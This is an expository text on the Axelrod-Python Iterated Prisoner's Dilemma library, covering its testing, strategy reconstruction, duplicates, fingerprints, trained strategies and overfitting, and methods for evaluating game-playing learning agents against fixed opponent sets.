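Each new strategy needs tests. The contributor names an opponent and writes down the exact moves that both players should make. The library then plays the match and checks that the moves are the same. Axelrod-Python's *Writing tests for the new strategy* uses Tit For Tat as its model. The Tit For Tat tests check the first move, the reply to each of the four possible outcomes, and short matches against Alternator, Cooperator, Defector, Random and fixed sequences of moves. They also check the strategy's labels and whether it plays the same way when it isn't given the match length.

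The library's reported test coverage is 100 per cent, up from 99.73 per cent in 2016. Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests, and it does not guarantee that the code is correct. Suppose the only test of Three Strikes used an opponent that plays CDDDCC, with CCCCDD as the expected reply. Every line of the function would run, but a faulty version that counted three defections in total, instead of three in a row, would also pass. A test against an opponent that plays DDCDC would catch the error, because the faulty version defects in round 5 and the correct one cooperates.

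The project also uses property-based testing, which *Property based testing and finding a bug* (2016) describes. The programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool called Hypothesis generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. This suits the tournament code, which has to work for any mix of players, match lengths and noise levels.

Neither kind of test compares a strategy with what its inventor meant. If a contributor misreads a paper, the tests will confirm the misreading.

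### Parameters and transformers

Some classes in the library stand for infinitely many strategies. `Random(p)` cooperates with probability *p*, and another class takes the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy. The class for finite state machines takes a list of transitions. In the notation of Axelrod-Python's *Strategy Archetypes*, (*a*, X, *b*, Y) means that a player in state *a* whose opponent has just played X plays Y and moves to state *b*. Tit For Tat needs one state and two transitions, (1, C, 1, C) and (1, D, 1, D). Grim needs two states:

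(1, C, 1, C), (1, D, 2, D), (2, C, 2, D), (2, D, 2, D).

Once the machine enters state 2, it never leaves.

A transformer takes a strategy's class and returns a modified class, which can enter tournaments like any other. Axelrod-Python's *Strategy Transformers* starts with one that reverses every move, so a flipped Cooperator always defects. Another flips moves at random with a chosen probability, and at 0.5 it turns any strategy into Random. A transformed strategy can therefore have new code and a new name but behave the same as an existing strategy.

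### Tournaments, populations and seeds

A match needs two players and a number of rounds. The organiser can add noise or a probability that the match ends after each round. A tournament takes the same options plus a number of repetitions, and a separate component decides who plays whom. In a spatial tournament, for example, players meet only their neighbours on a network. If neither player makes random choices and there is no noise, a match between them always goes the same way, so the library can store the result and reuse it.

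The library simulates populations with a version of Axelrod's evolutionary simulation and with a Moran process, a standard biological model of a small population of fixed size. In each step of the Moran process, every pair plays a match. The program then picks one player to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its score, and replaces another, chosen at random, with the copy. This repeats until all the players use the same strategy. Knight (2021), in *Axelrod Documentation*, starts a population with a Cooperator, a Defector, a Tit For Tat player and a Grudger. Their total scores per round in the first step are about 6, 7, 7 and 7, so they are almost equally likely to reproduce, and luck plays a large part in which strategy takes over.

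All these tools accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices so that anyone can repeat a run exactly. In the library's reconstruction of Axelrod's first tournament, changing the seed can change the winner. With 200 rounds and five repetitions, as in the original, Stein and Rapoport's program finishes first and Tit For Tat fourth under seed 1. Tit For Tat wins under seed 1408, and Grofman's program wins under seed 136.

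Until August 2020, a bug could make results irreproducible when the library ran matches in parallel. Release 4.10.0 fixed it by rewriting how the library handles seeds. Tests of random strategies also rely on particular seeds, so a change to the random numbers can break the tests even when the strategies still work. In July 2020 the maintainer Marc Harper (marcharper, 2020) described searching for new seeds for many tests and proposed moving the expected matches into one large file.

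### What the library contains

The library had 139 strategies in June 2016, more than 200 by version 3.0.0 in June 2017 and 237 in April 2021. The current release is 4.14.0, and Axelrod-Python's *Welcome to the documentation for the Axelrod Python library* gives a count of 243. Most of the growth therefore came in about the first two years. Knight counts 76 contributors and more than 40 pieces of research that use the library. The 26 contributors in 2016 included an undergraduate who had barely programmed before and a 15-year-old who wrote several strategies. Both co-authored the 2016 paper.

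The strategies fall into rough families, and some belong to more than one.

| Family | Example | How the example plays |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences | Alternator | Cooperates and defects in turn |
| Simple reciprocators | Tit For Two Tats | Defects after two defections in a row |
| Memory-one rules with probabilities | ZDGTFT-2 | Takes the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation |
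| Rules based on counts | Average Copier | Cooperates with a probability equal to the opponent's cooperation rate |
| Opponent classifiers | Adaptive Pavlov 2006 | Assigns the opponent to one of five types and replies accordingly |
| Entries to old tournaments | First by Graaskamp | Plays Tit For Tat for 50 rounds, defects once, then tests what kind of opponent it has |
| Teams | Meta Winner | Follows whichever member of a team of strategies would have scored best |
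| Finite state machines | Raider | Follows a table of states that an evolutionary search produced |
| Neural networks | Evolved ANN | Computes its move from 17 features of the history |
| Endgame defectors | BackStabber | Defects in the last two rounds |

One of the neural networks, EvolvedAttention, uses an attention mechanism and was trained through self-play. Most of the other trained strategies come from a companion package, Axelrod-dojo.

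### Rebuilding a strategy from a vague description

Contributors to Axelrod-Python rebuilt the entries to Axelrod's first tournament from the descriptions in his article. The library's *Strategy index* quotes each description and states what the contributors had to guess. Scott Feld's program lowers its probability of cooperating after its opponent cooperates, reaching one half by round 200. Axelrod doesn't say how quickly the probability falls, so the library lowers it at a constant rate. Graaskamp's program checks whether it is playing a program called Analogy, but no information about Analogy survives, so the library's version omits that check.

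The anonymous entry was the hardest to reproduce. It started with a 30 per cent chance of cooperating and adjusted that probability every ten moves by a process that Axelrod calls complex but doesn't explain. He adds that the probability often stayed between 30 and 70 per cent, so the library's version picks a probability in that range at random.

Downing's program matters most, because its matches largely determined the order of the nice entries in 1980. Axelrod describes the two probabilities it estimates and their starting values, but not how the program updates them. The contributors took the formula from a paper Downing published in 1975, and the claim that the program defects in the first two rounds from a set of lecture slides. The opponent's first move isn't a response to anything, so they chose to count it as a response to an imaginary cooperation before the match.

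This reading agrees with Axelrod's printed scores for the game against Tit For Tat. The rebuilt program defects twice and then cooperates, and each player scores 597, as in 1980. Comparing the scores of every pair in this way would test the guesses better than comparing final ranks does, at least for the programs that don't use random numbers.

Contributors have also changed the rebuilt programs over time. They rewrote the whole first-tournament set in December 2019, then corrected Downing's program again in April 2020 and its revised version that August. A ranking therefore applies to a particular release, and anyone repeating an old study needs the release it used. Glynatsi and colleagues' study of 195 strategies, for instance, used version 3.0.0.

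### Cheaters and strategies that know the match length

Some strategies take advantage of receiving the opponent as an object. Axelrod-Python's *Classifying the new strategy* names three kinds: Geller reads its opponent's code, Mind Bender rewrites it, and Mind Reader changes the opponent's internal data. The library labels each kind, and all three are excluded from its standard list of strategies and from the maintainers' regular tournament of the collection. The notes for release 4.11.0 in 2021 list the change "Remove cheating strategies", although the documentation still describes a separate list of them.

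Knowing the match length isn't cheating, but an organiser may still want to remove the advantage it gives. The organiser can filter out the 22 strategies that use the length or, since 2017, keep them and choose what information about the match the players receive. With the second option, strategies such as BackStabber have to play without the information they rely on.

### Duplicates

The contributor guidelines call for a strategy's other names and for references, partly so that people notice when the library already has it. Grim, Grudger and spiteful are all names for the same strategy, as are Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Pavlov. Different strategies can also be mistaken for each other. Mathieu and Delahaye warn that some authors confuse Tit For Two Tats with Hard Tit For Tat, which is much less forgiving.

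Some duplicate strategies still got into the library. EasyGo and Fool Me Forever both defect until the opponent defects and then cooperate for the rest of the match. Glynatsi and Knight discovered that the two strategies were identical only after they had finished 14th and 15th in the tournaments with random endings. Their medians differed slightly, 0.0708 and 0.0710, because each strategy had entered a different random set of tournaments. Slow Tit For Two Tats was a copy of Tit For Two Tats, and the two finished third and fourth in the noisy tournaments. The maintainers have since removed both copies.

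The library includes some duplicate strategies on purpose. Cooperator is the same as `Random(1)` and Defector is the same as `Random(0)`, but both are useful examples for beginners.

### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a way to compare strategies by how they play instead of by their names or code. The library added one in 2016, based on work by the mathematician Daniel Ashlock and colleagues. It measures a strategy's average score against a modified Tit For Tat that cooperates with probability *x*, defects with probability *y*, and otherwise plays Tit For Tat. The scores for many values of *x* and *y* form a surface, which the library draws as a coloured map.

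For simple strategies, one can work out the long-run score by hand. The formulas apply when *x* and *y* are both positive and sum to at most 1.

| Strategy | Average score per round | *x* = 0.1, *y* = 0.3 | *x* = *y* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 3(1 − *y*) | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| Always Defect | 1 + 4*x* | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Tit For Tat | (3*x*² + 5*xy* + *y*²)/(*x* + *y*)² | 1.69 | 2.25 |

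Always Cooperate and Tit For Tat score differently at the first point but the same at the second, so the fingerprint covers many points.

Two strategies can have identical fingerprint surfaces and still play differently. The modified Tit For Tat eventually defects, and EasyGo always cooperates after that, so its long-run fingerprint is the same as Always Cooperate's. But in a 200-round match against Always Cooperate, EasyGo defects every round and scores 1,000 points, while a second Always Cooperate scores 600. Short simulated matches would show some of this difference because they include the opening rounds.

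The library's second type, the transitive fingerprint, deals with this case. It records how often a strategy cooperates in each round against a range of opponents, by default random players whose cooperation rates run from 0 to 1. Against the player that always cooperates, EasyGo and Always Cooperate look completely different, while EasyGo and Fool Me Forever would look the same. No set of test opponents can distinguish every pair of different strategies, because two strategies may differ only after a history that none of the tests produces. Fingerprints are therefore good for finding possible duplicates, but somebody has to read the code to confirm them.

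### Generating whole classes of strategies

Mathieu and Delahaye avoid choosing strategies by hand. They define memory(*X*, *Y*) as the class of all strategies without random moves that depend only on the player's own last *X* moves and the opponent's last *Y*, and they enter the whole class in a tournament. A string of letters describes each strategy completely. In memory(1,1) the first letter is the opening move, and the other four are the moves after CC, CD, DC and DD. Tit For Tat is cCDCD and Grim is cCDDD. The number of strings in a class is

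2^max(*X*, *Y*) × 2^(2^(*X* + *Y*)).

This gives 32 for memory(1,1), 1,024 for memory(1,2) and 262,144 for memory(2,2). For memory(3,3) it is about 1.5 × 10²⁰.

These classes contain duplicates too. Always Defect and Always Cooperate each appear four times in memory(1,1). A player that never cooperates, for example, never uses its instructions for CC and CD, so changing them doesn't change how it plays. Without noise, the 32 strings describe only 26 different ways of playing. Mathieu and Delahaye left the duplicates in because removing them made little difference in the small class and is almost impossible in the large ones.

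Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and an evolutionary simulation like Axelrod's followed each tournament. Always Defect won the memory(1,1) tournament but died out in the simulation once the strategies it exploited had gone. Mathieu and Delahaye derived four new strategies from the winners of the larger classes. One of them, t_spiteful, plays Tit For Tat until the opponent defects twice in a row and then always defects. They then tested the four in a field of 5,021 strategies, made up of 17 classic strategies, the four new ones, and 1,250 drawn at random from each of memory(2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,5). Over twenty such fields, three of the new strategies took the first three places.

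This is good evidence that the method can find strong strategies, and some of it applies to the library. The library includes one of the four, winner12, which came 11th of 195 by median rank in Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments without noise. Most of the strategies ahead of it had been trained on the library's collection. The library also includes the rule behind t_spiteful, under the name Spiteful Tit For Tat, which came second in the noisy tournaments with noise below 0.5. Tit For Tat did less well in Mathieu and Delahaye's tests, finishing 13th when they added it to the 1,024 strategies of memory(1,2).

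Generating every strategy in a class removes personal taste from the choice of opponents, but only within that class. Average Copier and the opponent classifiers can't appear in any of these classes, because they use random moves or the whole history. Neither can Gradual, a 1996 strategy from the Lille group that answers the opponent's *n*th defection with *n* defections. Gradual came fourth in the field of 5,021, but it was in that field only because Mathieu and Delahaye had included it among their 17 classics.

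The Axelrod-Python library includes strategies that use long memories, random moves and opponent modelling, but only those that somebody found interesting enough to write down or train. It contains many slightly different versions of popular ideas and lacks many short rules that nobody has named.

The large classes also favour strategies that give up on cooperation quickly, which may be part of the reason t_spiteful did so well there. A random member of memory(5,5) follows a table of 1,024 arbitrary replies, so it will often respond to cooperation no better than Random does, and the best reply to Random is to defect every time.

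## Strategies trained against the library

Most of the classes that Mathieu and Delahaye defined are too large to enter whole in a tournament. A search algorithm instead tries a few thousand strategies, scores them against a set of opponents, and builds new ones from those that score best. Axelrod took the opponents for his search from the second tournament, and wrote in 1987 that nobody had yet used a genetic algorithm on a game.

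### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm treats each candidate as a string of genes and breeds the successful ones. Axelrod looked at deterministic strategies that base each move on the last three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories, and one gene, C or D, gives the move after each. A match has no history at the start, so six more genes stand for the two players' imaginary moves in the three rounds before it. The 70 genes allow 2⁷⁰ strings, or about 10²¹. Of the 64 history genes, Tit For Tat has a C in the 32 whose history ends with the opponent cooperating, and a D in the other 32.

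Axelrod used eight entries from the second tournament as opponents. Programs' scores against those eight account for 98 per cent of the variance in their tournament averages, and he weighted the eight scores to match those averages as closely as possible.

Each run started with twenty random strings. In every generation, each strategy played 151 rounds against each of the eight. A strategy with an average score mated once, one that scored a standard deviation above the average mated twice, and one a standard deviation below did not mate. Each pair of parents had two offspring. The algorithm cut both parents' strings at the same point and swapped the ends, on average once per string, then flipped a gene in about half the strings. A run lasted 50 generations, and Axelrod did 40 runs.

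The typical run started with random strategies and produced a population whose median member scored as well as Tit For Tat. Most of the evolved strategies also played like Tit For Tat, making the same choice 95 per cent of the time. They kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, answered a sudden defection with a defection, and kept defecting after three rounds of mutual defection.

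In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450 points, well above Tit For Tat's 428. These strategies defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, then used the opponent's response to distinguish what kind of player it was. They exploited one of the eight opponents and returned to cooperation with most of the others, although they lost some cooperation with two. None of the submitted programs could do this, and the opening defection broke Axelrod's rule about never defecting first.

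The other runs got stuck. An opening defection loses points unless the rest of the string already makes good use of the response, so a population that had settled on reciprocity could not easily reach the better strategy. Only 5 of 40 runs found it when each offspring had a single parent, compared with 11 when offspring had two, a barely significant difference.

Axelrod thought the strategies in the eleven populations that did better than Tit For Tat were probably not very robust elsewhere, since they had adapted to eight opponents in fixed proportions. In an evolving population, they would also wipe out the opponent they were exploiting. In ten more runs, he had the strategies play one another instead of the eight opponents. Cooperation declined at first because random strings rarely reward it, but after ten or twenty generations strategies that reciprocated began to spread and scores recovered.

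### Five kinds of strategy

Thirty years later, the Axelrod-Python library provided about twenty times as many opponents. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 2017 study by Marc Harper and colleagues, trained five general types of strategy, called archetypes, against them. An archetype fixes how a strategy turns the history of play into a move, and training sets its numerical parameters. The scores below come from the noise-free tournament of 176 strategies.

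| Archetype | What the search sets | Best example | Points a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A move for each of 64 partial histories | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 2.955 |
| Gambler | A probability of cooperating for each of 64 partial histories | PSO Gambler 2_2_2 | 2.938 |
| Finite state machine | A move and a next state for each state and opponent's move | Evolved FSM 16 | 2.952 |
| Hidden Markov model | Probabilities of cooperating and of changing state | Evolved HMM 5 | 2.954 |
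| Neural network | The weights on 17 features of the history | Evolved ANN 5 | 2.912 |

The three twos in the lookup table's name refer to the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two. Those six moves give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, the same number as Axelrod's three rounds of history. The table uses the opponent's first two moves in place of the oldest of those rounds. Tables that included opening moves generally did better than those that did not, and Harper and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter.

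The archetypes overlap, because the search made 52 of the Gambler's 64 probabilities either 0 or 1, so it is nearly a lookup table. The sixteen-state machine uses only fourteen of its states, and the neural network has just five nodes in its single hidden layer. Without noise, the best and worst of the five archetypes differed by only 0.043 points a round.

### The search

The study trained every archetype except the Gambler with an evolutionary algorithm. By default, the algorithm keeps the 10 best of 40 candidates in each generation and replaces the other 30 with mutated and recombined versions, using a mutation rate of 10 per cent. Over 500 generations it tests about 15,000 candidates, each of which plays every training opponent many times. For a lookup table with 64 entries, this is a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible versions.

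The Gambler's probabilities came from particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate sets of probabilities move through the space of possible values, each drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point the whole swarm has found. Harper and colleagues call both methods reinforcement learning, but the finished strategies do not learn during a match, because their numbers change only between trials of the search.

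The algorithm also needs an objective to maximize, which for most of the strategies was their average score. The software can also reward a lead over the opponent, which the study did not use, or success in taking over a population.

The search sometimes rediscovered known strategies. A lookup table using only the previous round became Grim. A slightly larger table became Mathieu and Delahaye's Winner12 in fewer than ten generations.

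### Results against 176 strategies

Each match lasted 200 rounds, and Harper and colleagues repeated the tournament 50,000 times. They left out strategies that use the match length or inspect their opponents. Trained strategies took the top eleven places. The best strategy written by a person, DBS, came twelfth with 2.857 points a round. Tit For Tat never finished first.

The leaders were very close. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 had a median rank of second but once fell to eighth, so the order of the first three depended partly on luck.

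Ranking by matches won gives a different list. Always Defect and Aggravater, which plays like Grim but opens with three defections, each won an average of 161.6 of their 175 matches. The eleven leading trained strategies won between 34 and 57, and none is among the fifteen with the most wins.

The trained strategies never defect first, but unlike Tit For Tat they can win a match. Most strong opponents also cooperate throughout, so the match ends level. When a weaker opponent defects, the trained strategies retaliate, and they sometimes keep defecting if the opponent lets them.

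In Axelrod's eleven runs, by contrast, the best strategies opened with a defection. Harper and colleagues suggest that training produced nice strategies because of the opponents in the library. Several of these retaliate harshly, such as Grim and Fool Me Once, which defects permanently after the opponent's second defection. Testing such an opponent with an early defection can end cooperation for the rest of the match.

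### Five per cent noise

The study included a second tournament with 5 per cent noise. The strategies whose names end in "Noise 05" had been trained at that noise level.

| Strategy | Place without noise | Points | Place with 5% noise | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.955 | below 15 | |
| Evolved HMM 5 | 2 | 2.954 | 6 | 2.392 |
| Evolved FSM 16 | 3 | 2.952 | 10 | 2.375 |
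| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 | 5 | 2.919 | 3 | 2.515 |
| Evolved ANN 5 | 7 | 2.912 | 4 | 2.410 |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 | 11 | 2.864 | 2 | 2.534 |
| DBS | 12 | 2.857 | 1 | 2.573 |

Training with noise lowered the sixteen-state machine's score by 0.033 points a round when there was no noise and raised it by 0.140 when there was. But a Gambler trained with noise finished eleventh, behind several strategies trained without it.

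The winning lookup table probably fell so far because it depends on a few specific moves. Harper and colleagues point out that noise makes the last two rounds hard to interpret, since an accident can look like a probe, a retaliation or an apology. The table also uses the opponent's first two moves for the rest of the match, and with 5 per cent noise there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them is an accident.

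DBS won 75 per cent of the noisy tournaments and never finished below third, but it took six times as long to run as the sixteen-state machine. With its default settings, DBS does not win at 1 per cent noise.

### Training to take over a population

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained three finite state machines to take over a population in a Moran process. Each training population started with equal numbers of the candidate and one of 150 opponents from the library, and the candidate's score was how often it took over.

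Two of the three machines developed a handshake, an opening sequence that lets a strategy recognise its own copies, although nobody had programmed one in. TF1 opens with two cooperations and a defection, and then cooperates with opponents that did the same. TF2 opens with a cooperation and a defection. The third machine, TF3, was trained with 1 per cent noise and has no handshake.

A simplified handshaker shows why this objective favours the trick. Suppose it opens like TF1, cooperates from then on with anyone whose opening matched, and defects against everyone else. In 200 rounds it scores 598 against a copy of itself, only two points less than full cooperation. Against Tit For Tat it scores 208 and Tit For Tat scores 203. These are the total scores in a population of twelve:

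| Population | Each handshaker | Each Tit For Tat player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 handshaker, 11 Tit For Tat | 2,288 | 6,203 |
| 6 of each | 4,238 | 4,218 |
| 11 handshakers, 1 Tit For Tat | 6,188 | 2,233 |

The handshaker does very badly as a lone newcomer, does about as well as its rivals when it makes up half the population, and is almost impossible to displace once it is common. Training that starts from an even split never penalises its weakness as a newcomer.

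The results for all pairs of 164 strategies show the same pattern. In populations of fourteen, Evolved FSM 16, which had trained for score, was the best invader. A single copy took over in 21 per cent of cases on average, compared with 7 per cent for a newcomer with no advantage. TF1 ranked 46th as an invader, but when it made up thirteen of the fourteen players, it took over 99.7 per cent of the time, second only to CollectiveStrategy, whose designer had given it a handshake. In the 2017 tournament, TF1 and TF2 were among the ten strategies that won the most matches, but neither was among the fifteen with the highest scores.

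### The training opponents were also the test opponents

The 2017 study does not report scores against opponents used in training separately from scores against new ones. Most of the strategies were trained on an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several others but largely overlapped with the tournament version. Axelrod's entrants had to guess whom they would face, whereas the search could try thousands of candidates against the actual programs and keep whatever worked. A high score in this tournament therefore measures how well a strategy fits this collection.

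PSO Gambler Mem1, which came tenth, shows how scores depend on which strategies are in the collection. It cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.52 after only the opponent defects, 0 after only the Gambler defects, and 0.12 after mutual defection. EasyGo always cooperates once its opponent has defected. After its first defection against EasyGo, the Gambler has an 88 per cent chance of defecting again in the next round, and if it does, it keeps defecting and gets 5 points a round. Otherwise the two cooperate for 3 points each. The Gambler's long-run average against EasyGo is therefore 4.76, while Tit For Tat returns to cooperation and gets 3.

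The field also included Fool Me Forever, a duplicate of EasyGo. Together the two entries raise the Gambler's average by 0.02 points a round relative to Tit For Tat's, several times the 0.003-point gap between first and third place.

Harper and colleagues accept that the best parameters depend on the opponents, and that the top rankings sometimes change as the library grows. They argue that their collection is large and diverse, with strategies from decades of research and more than 50 contributors, whereas earlier researchers trained and tested on a handful. This defence has some merit, because a table of 64 moves can't hold a separate plan for each of 170 opponents and has to rely on patterns that many of them share. The trained strategies also stayed ahead of DBS, which most of them had never faced in training.

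The study that drew thousands of random fields from the library, with varying match lengths and noise, gives better evidence on transfer. The table shows how many of the top fifteen strategies by median rank had been trained to score well against the library. The last two rows are from Glynatsi and Knight's earlier version of the study, and the others are from Glynatsi and colleagues.

| Type of tournament | Trained strategies in the top fifteen |
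|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | 10 |
| Noise of at most 10% | 7 |
| Random ending, at most 10% a round | 5 |
| Noise and random ending, both at most 10% | 1 |
| Noise of any level below 50% | 0 |
| Random ending, any probability | 0 |

The ten in the first row took the first ten places, so the trained strategies don't need the exact field or match length they trained on. Glynatsi and colleagues expected this, because the opponents still came from the same library. The count drops as conditions move away from the training conditions. The last row is a harsh test, since many of its matches end almost at once. The fifth row is more worrying, because one might expect a strategy trained at 5 per cent noise to cope reasonably well at 15 or 20. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that strategies trained in narrow conditions tend to overfit, adapting to details of their training that don't hold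 elsewhere.

The trained strategies led the tournament of 272 strategies but did less well against opponents from outside the library. When Knight and colleagues added the library's strategies to the 1980 field one at a time, none of them won, trained or not. The 1980 programs probably had fewer of the weaknesses that the trained strategies had learned to exploit. Tit For Tat and Borufsen's program, both written by people who had not seen the other entries, did better in that field.

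### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have moved to learning methods in which players update their behaviour from the payoffs they receive, but they train against far fewer strategies than the library contains. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 49 learners and 49 fixed opponents. The fixed opponents were seven copies each of seven known strategies, including Tit For Tat, Grim, Omega TFT and Gradual. Each learner kept a table estimating the long-run payoff of each move after each of 20 possible histories (four after the first round and sixteen later), and updated it after every match.

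The reward for a move was 80 per cent of that round's payoff, plus 20 per cent of the match average if the learner had done at least as well as its opponent. The payoffs in training were 3, 2, 0.1 and 0, which made mutual defection especially unattractive. Training produced a strategy that the study calls memory-two bilateral reciprocity. It copies the opponent's last move, with two exceptions:

- If it cooperated in the first round and the opponent defected, it cooperates again in the second.
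- After two rounds of mutual defection, it cooperates once.

The new strategy took over a simulated population that included fifteen others. The average score settled at 2.938 points a round under the usual payoffs, compared with 2.900 without the new strategy.

These results depend heavily on an unusual rule that every player chooses its first move at random. When two copies of the new strategy meet in a 20-round match, they score 60 points each if both open with cooperation, an average of 59.5 if one does, and 56 if neither does. That averages 2.94 a round, the same as in the simulation. Two Tit For Tat players average only 2.25, because they alternate defections after a mixed opening and defect throughout if both open with defection. In Axelrod's tournaments and the library's, both Tit For Tat players would open with cooperation and score 3 a round, so the new strategy's main advantage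 over Tit For Tat would disappear.

For testing, Su and colleagues added eight zero-determinant strategies, three recently published strategies and more than 10,000 random memory-one strategies, and varied the match length, noise level and payoffs. With 5 per cent noise, the new strategy shared the population with a generous version of Tit For Tat. It did worse in games where taking turns to defect scores at least as well as mutual cooperation.

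Neither of the study's two main fields includes Always Defect. Against it, the new strategy would cooperate in every third round and average 0.67 points per round, the same as Generous Tit For Tat with a forgiveness rate of 1/3. The tests also leave out most of the library, so they can't show how the strategy would rank against those trained in 2017.

In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026) combined the same kind of learning with evolutionary selection in a population of 100. With 2 per cent noise, players cooperated in 81 per cent of rounds, and strategies that remember two rounds made up 61 per cent of the population. Cooperation collapsed when noise exceeded about 15 per cent.

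All three two-round strategies they examined took over a population of defectors every time, which they describe as ten times the rate expected by chance. In a population of 100, that implies that the invaders began with about ten players. This makes their success less surprising, because the threshold Axelrod found for reciprocators to invade defectors was just under 5 per cent. The strategies competed only with others in the same simulation, so the study gives no evidence about how they would do against the library.

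## Testing a learning agent against a fixed set of opponents

Researchers who train learning agents often score them only against one another, as Li and colleagues did. These scores can be misleadingly high or low. Two players who always cooperate earn 3 points a round each in the IPD, the same as two Tit For Tat players, so the score doesn't show that the cooperators would get 0 against a defector. The Handshake strategy scores 598 out of 600 against its own copy but came last in the library's field of 204.

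Self-play (play between agents trained together) can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose two friends, one who prefers Bach and one who prefers Stravinsky, choose separately which concert to attend. If they choose the same concert, the friend who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose different concerts, both get 0. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) describes a strategy called Determined, which finds the equilibrium with its own highest payoff and always plays its part in it. If both friends use Determined, each always chooses their favourite concert and both get 0. Against an opponent that adapts, Determined gets 2 every time.

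In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play shows even less, because the two players' scores always average zero.

### The case for a shared set

Testing against a few baselines is better than self-play, but the choice of baselines can decide the result. Zawadzki and colleagues reviewed eight earlier experiments on learning algorithms for repeated games. The experiments compared 2 to 11 algorithms over 50 to a million rounds, and some of the papers did not state how many games or runs they used. Most of the experiments set a new algorithm against one or two opponents to argue for it. Larger line-ups could be less varied than they looked, as in one paper whose seven algorithms included four versions of the method it was introducing.

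If every agent meets the same opponents under the same rules, researchers can compare scores directly, and none of them can choose opponents that suit a new method. Researchers can easily pick such opponents, even by accident. For example, Always Defect comes first when the only other strategies are Always Cooperate and Tit For Tat.

Shared code also removes differences between two people's versions of the same algorithm, and it lets others find mistakes, as contributors to Axelrod-Python did with Downing's program. Anyone can rerun the test with the same release, settings and seeds. Because the opponents don't change, a researcher can add a new agent years later without redoing the old comparisons.

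The set needs weak and odd opponents as well as strong ones. In rock-paper-scissors, random play breaks even on average against any opponent, so it looks excellent in a test against only champions. Only flawed opponents can test whether an agent can spot a pattern and exploit it. Odd programs such as Tester and Tranquilizer helped distinguish between Axelrod's nice entries.

### Splitting the opponents and scoring the agent

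The experimenter sets aside some opponents, trains the agent against the rest, and scores it on the held-out ones. Near-copies should go on the same side of the split. For example, `Random(1)` always cooperates, so an agent trained against Cooperator has already trained against the same behavior. Repeating the test with different splits shows how much the score depends on which opponents are held out.

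Match length, noise and the number of repetitions also need to be set before any results come in. A random ending is the safer choice for the IPD. Running every match with and without noise also makes sense, since noise changed the ranking of the library's strategies.

Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the average score of player *a* against player *b* over many matches, and let *P* be the set of *n* test opponents. The agent's average return is

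(1/*n*) × Σ *u*(*a*, *b*), summed over every *b* in *P*,

and its worst case is the smallest *u*(*a*, *b*) in the set. Exploitability is the most that any possible opponent could score against the agent, including opponents that nobody has written:

exploitability(*a*) = max *u*(*b*, *a*), over every possible strategy *b*.

This definition suits zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, a player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1,000 in a match of 1,000 throws. A random player has an exploitability of zero.

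In the IPD, the opponent can gain without the agent losing, so a test needs to report both players' scores. The table gives points per round in long matches without noise.

| Strategy | The lowest score an opponent can hold it to | The most an opponent can earn against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 0 | 5 |
| Always Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit For Tat | 1 | 3 |
| Generous Tit For Tat (forgiveness 1/3) | 0.67 | 3 |

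The best reply to Tit For Tat is to cooperate, which earns the opponent 3 and doesn't lower Tit For Tat's score. A high number in the last column is therefore not a fault in itself. No strategy can guarantee itself a higher score than Always Defect does, but opponents have no reason to cooperate with it.

Exploitability usually takes too much computation to calculate exactly, because it depends on every possible strategy. One substitute is the highest score that any member of the test set achieves against the agent. Another is to freeze the agent and train a new one to beat it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this second method to the video game Street Fighter, training the exploiter with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Agents trained in two-player competition were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in the single-player game, but they still had weaknesses that an exploiter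 could learn to use.

A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, since a better exploiter might do more damage. An exploiter that starts from random play may also hardly ever win against a strong agent, which leaves it nothing to learn from. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, therefore starts its exploiters from an agent already trained by imitation.

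In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of estimating how badly a program can be beaten. They played each of 43 programs against the others in the set, and also trained eight exploiters against it, using two learning algorithms with four lengths of memory. On average, the strongest opponent in the set won by 316 points and the best trained exploiter by 420. Testing against the fixed set therefore revealed about three quarters of the loss that training did, with much less computation.

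### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors programs

The 43 programs come from two competitions that Darse Billings ran around 2000. Entrants wrote 25 of them, and the organisers added 18 simple ones. Some of these always throw rock, rotate through the three moves or play the digits of pi. Others favour certain moves depending on what the opponent has just played. A match lasts 1,000 throws. Lanctot and colleagues put the programs into OpenSpiel, an open-source collection of games for research, and compare the resulting set of opponents to Axelrod's tournaments.

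Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first competition. It keeps several predictors of the opponent's next move, some based on frequencies and some on matching recent history. For each predictor it considers several replies, including ones that assume the opponent is predicting it, and plays the combination of predictor and reply that would have done best so far. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second competition with more predictors of the same kind.

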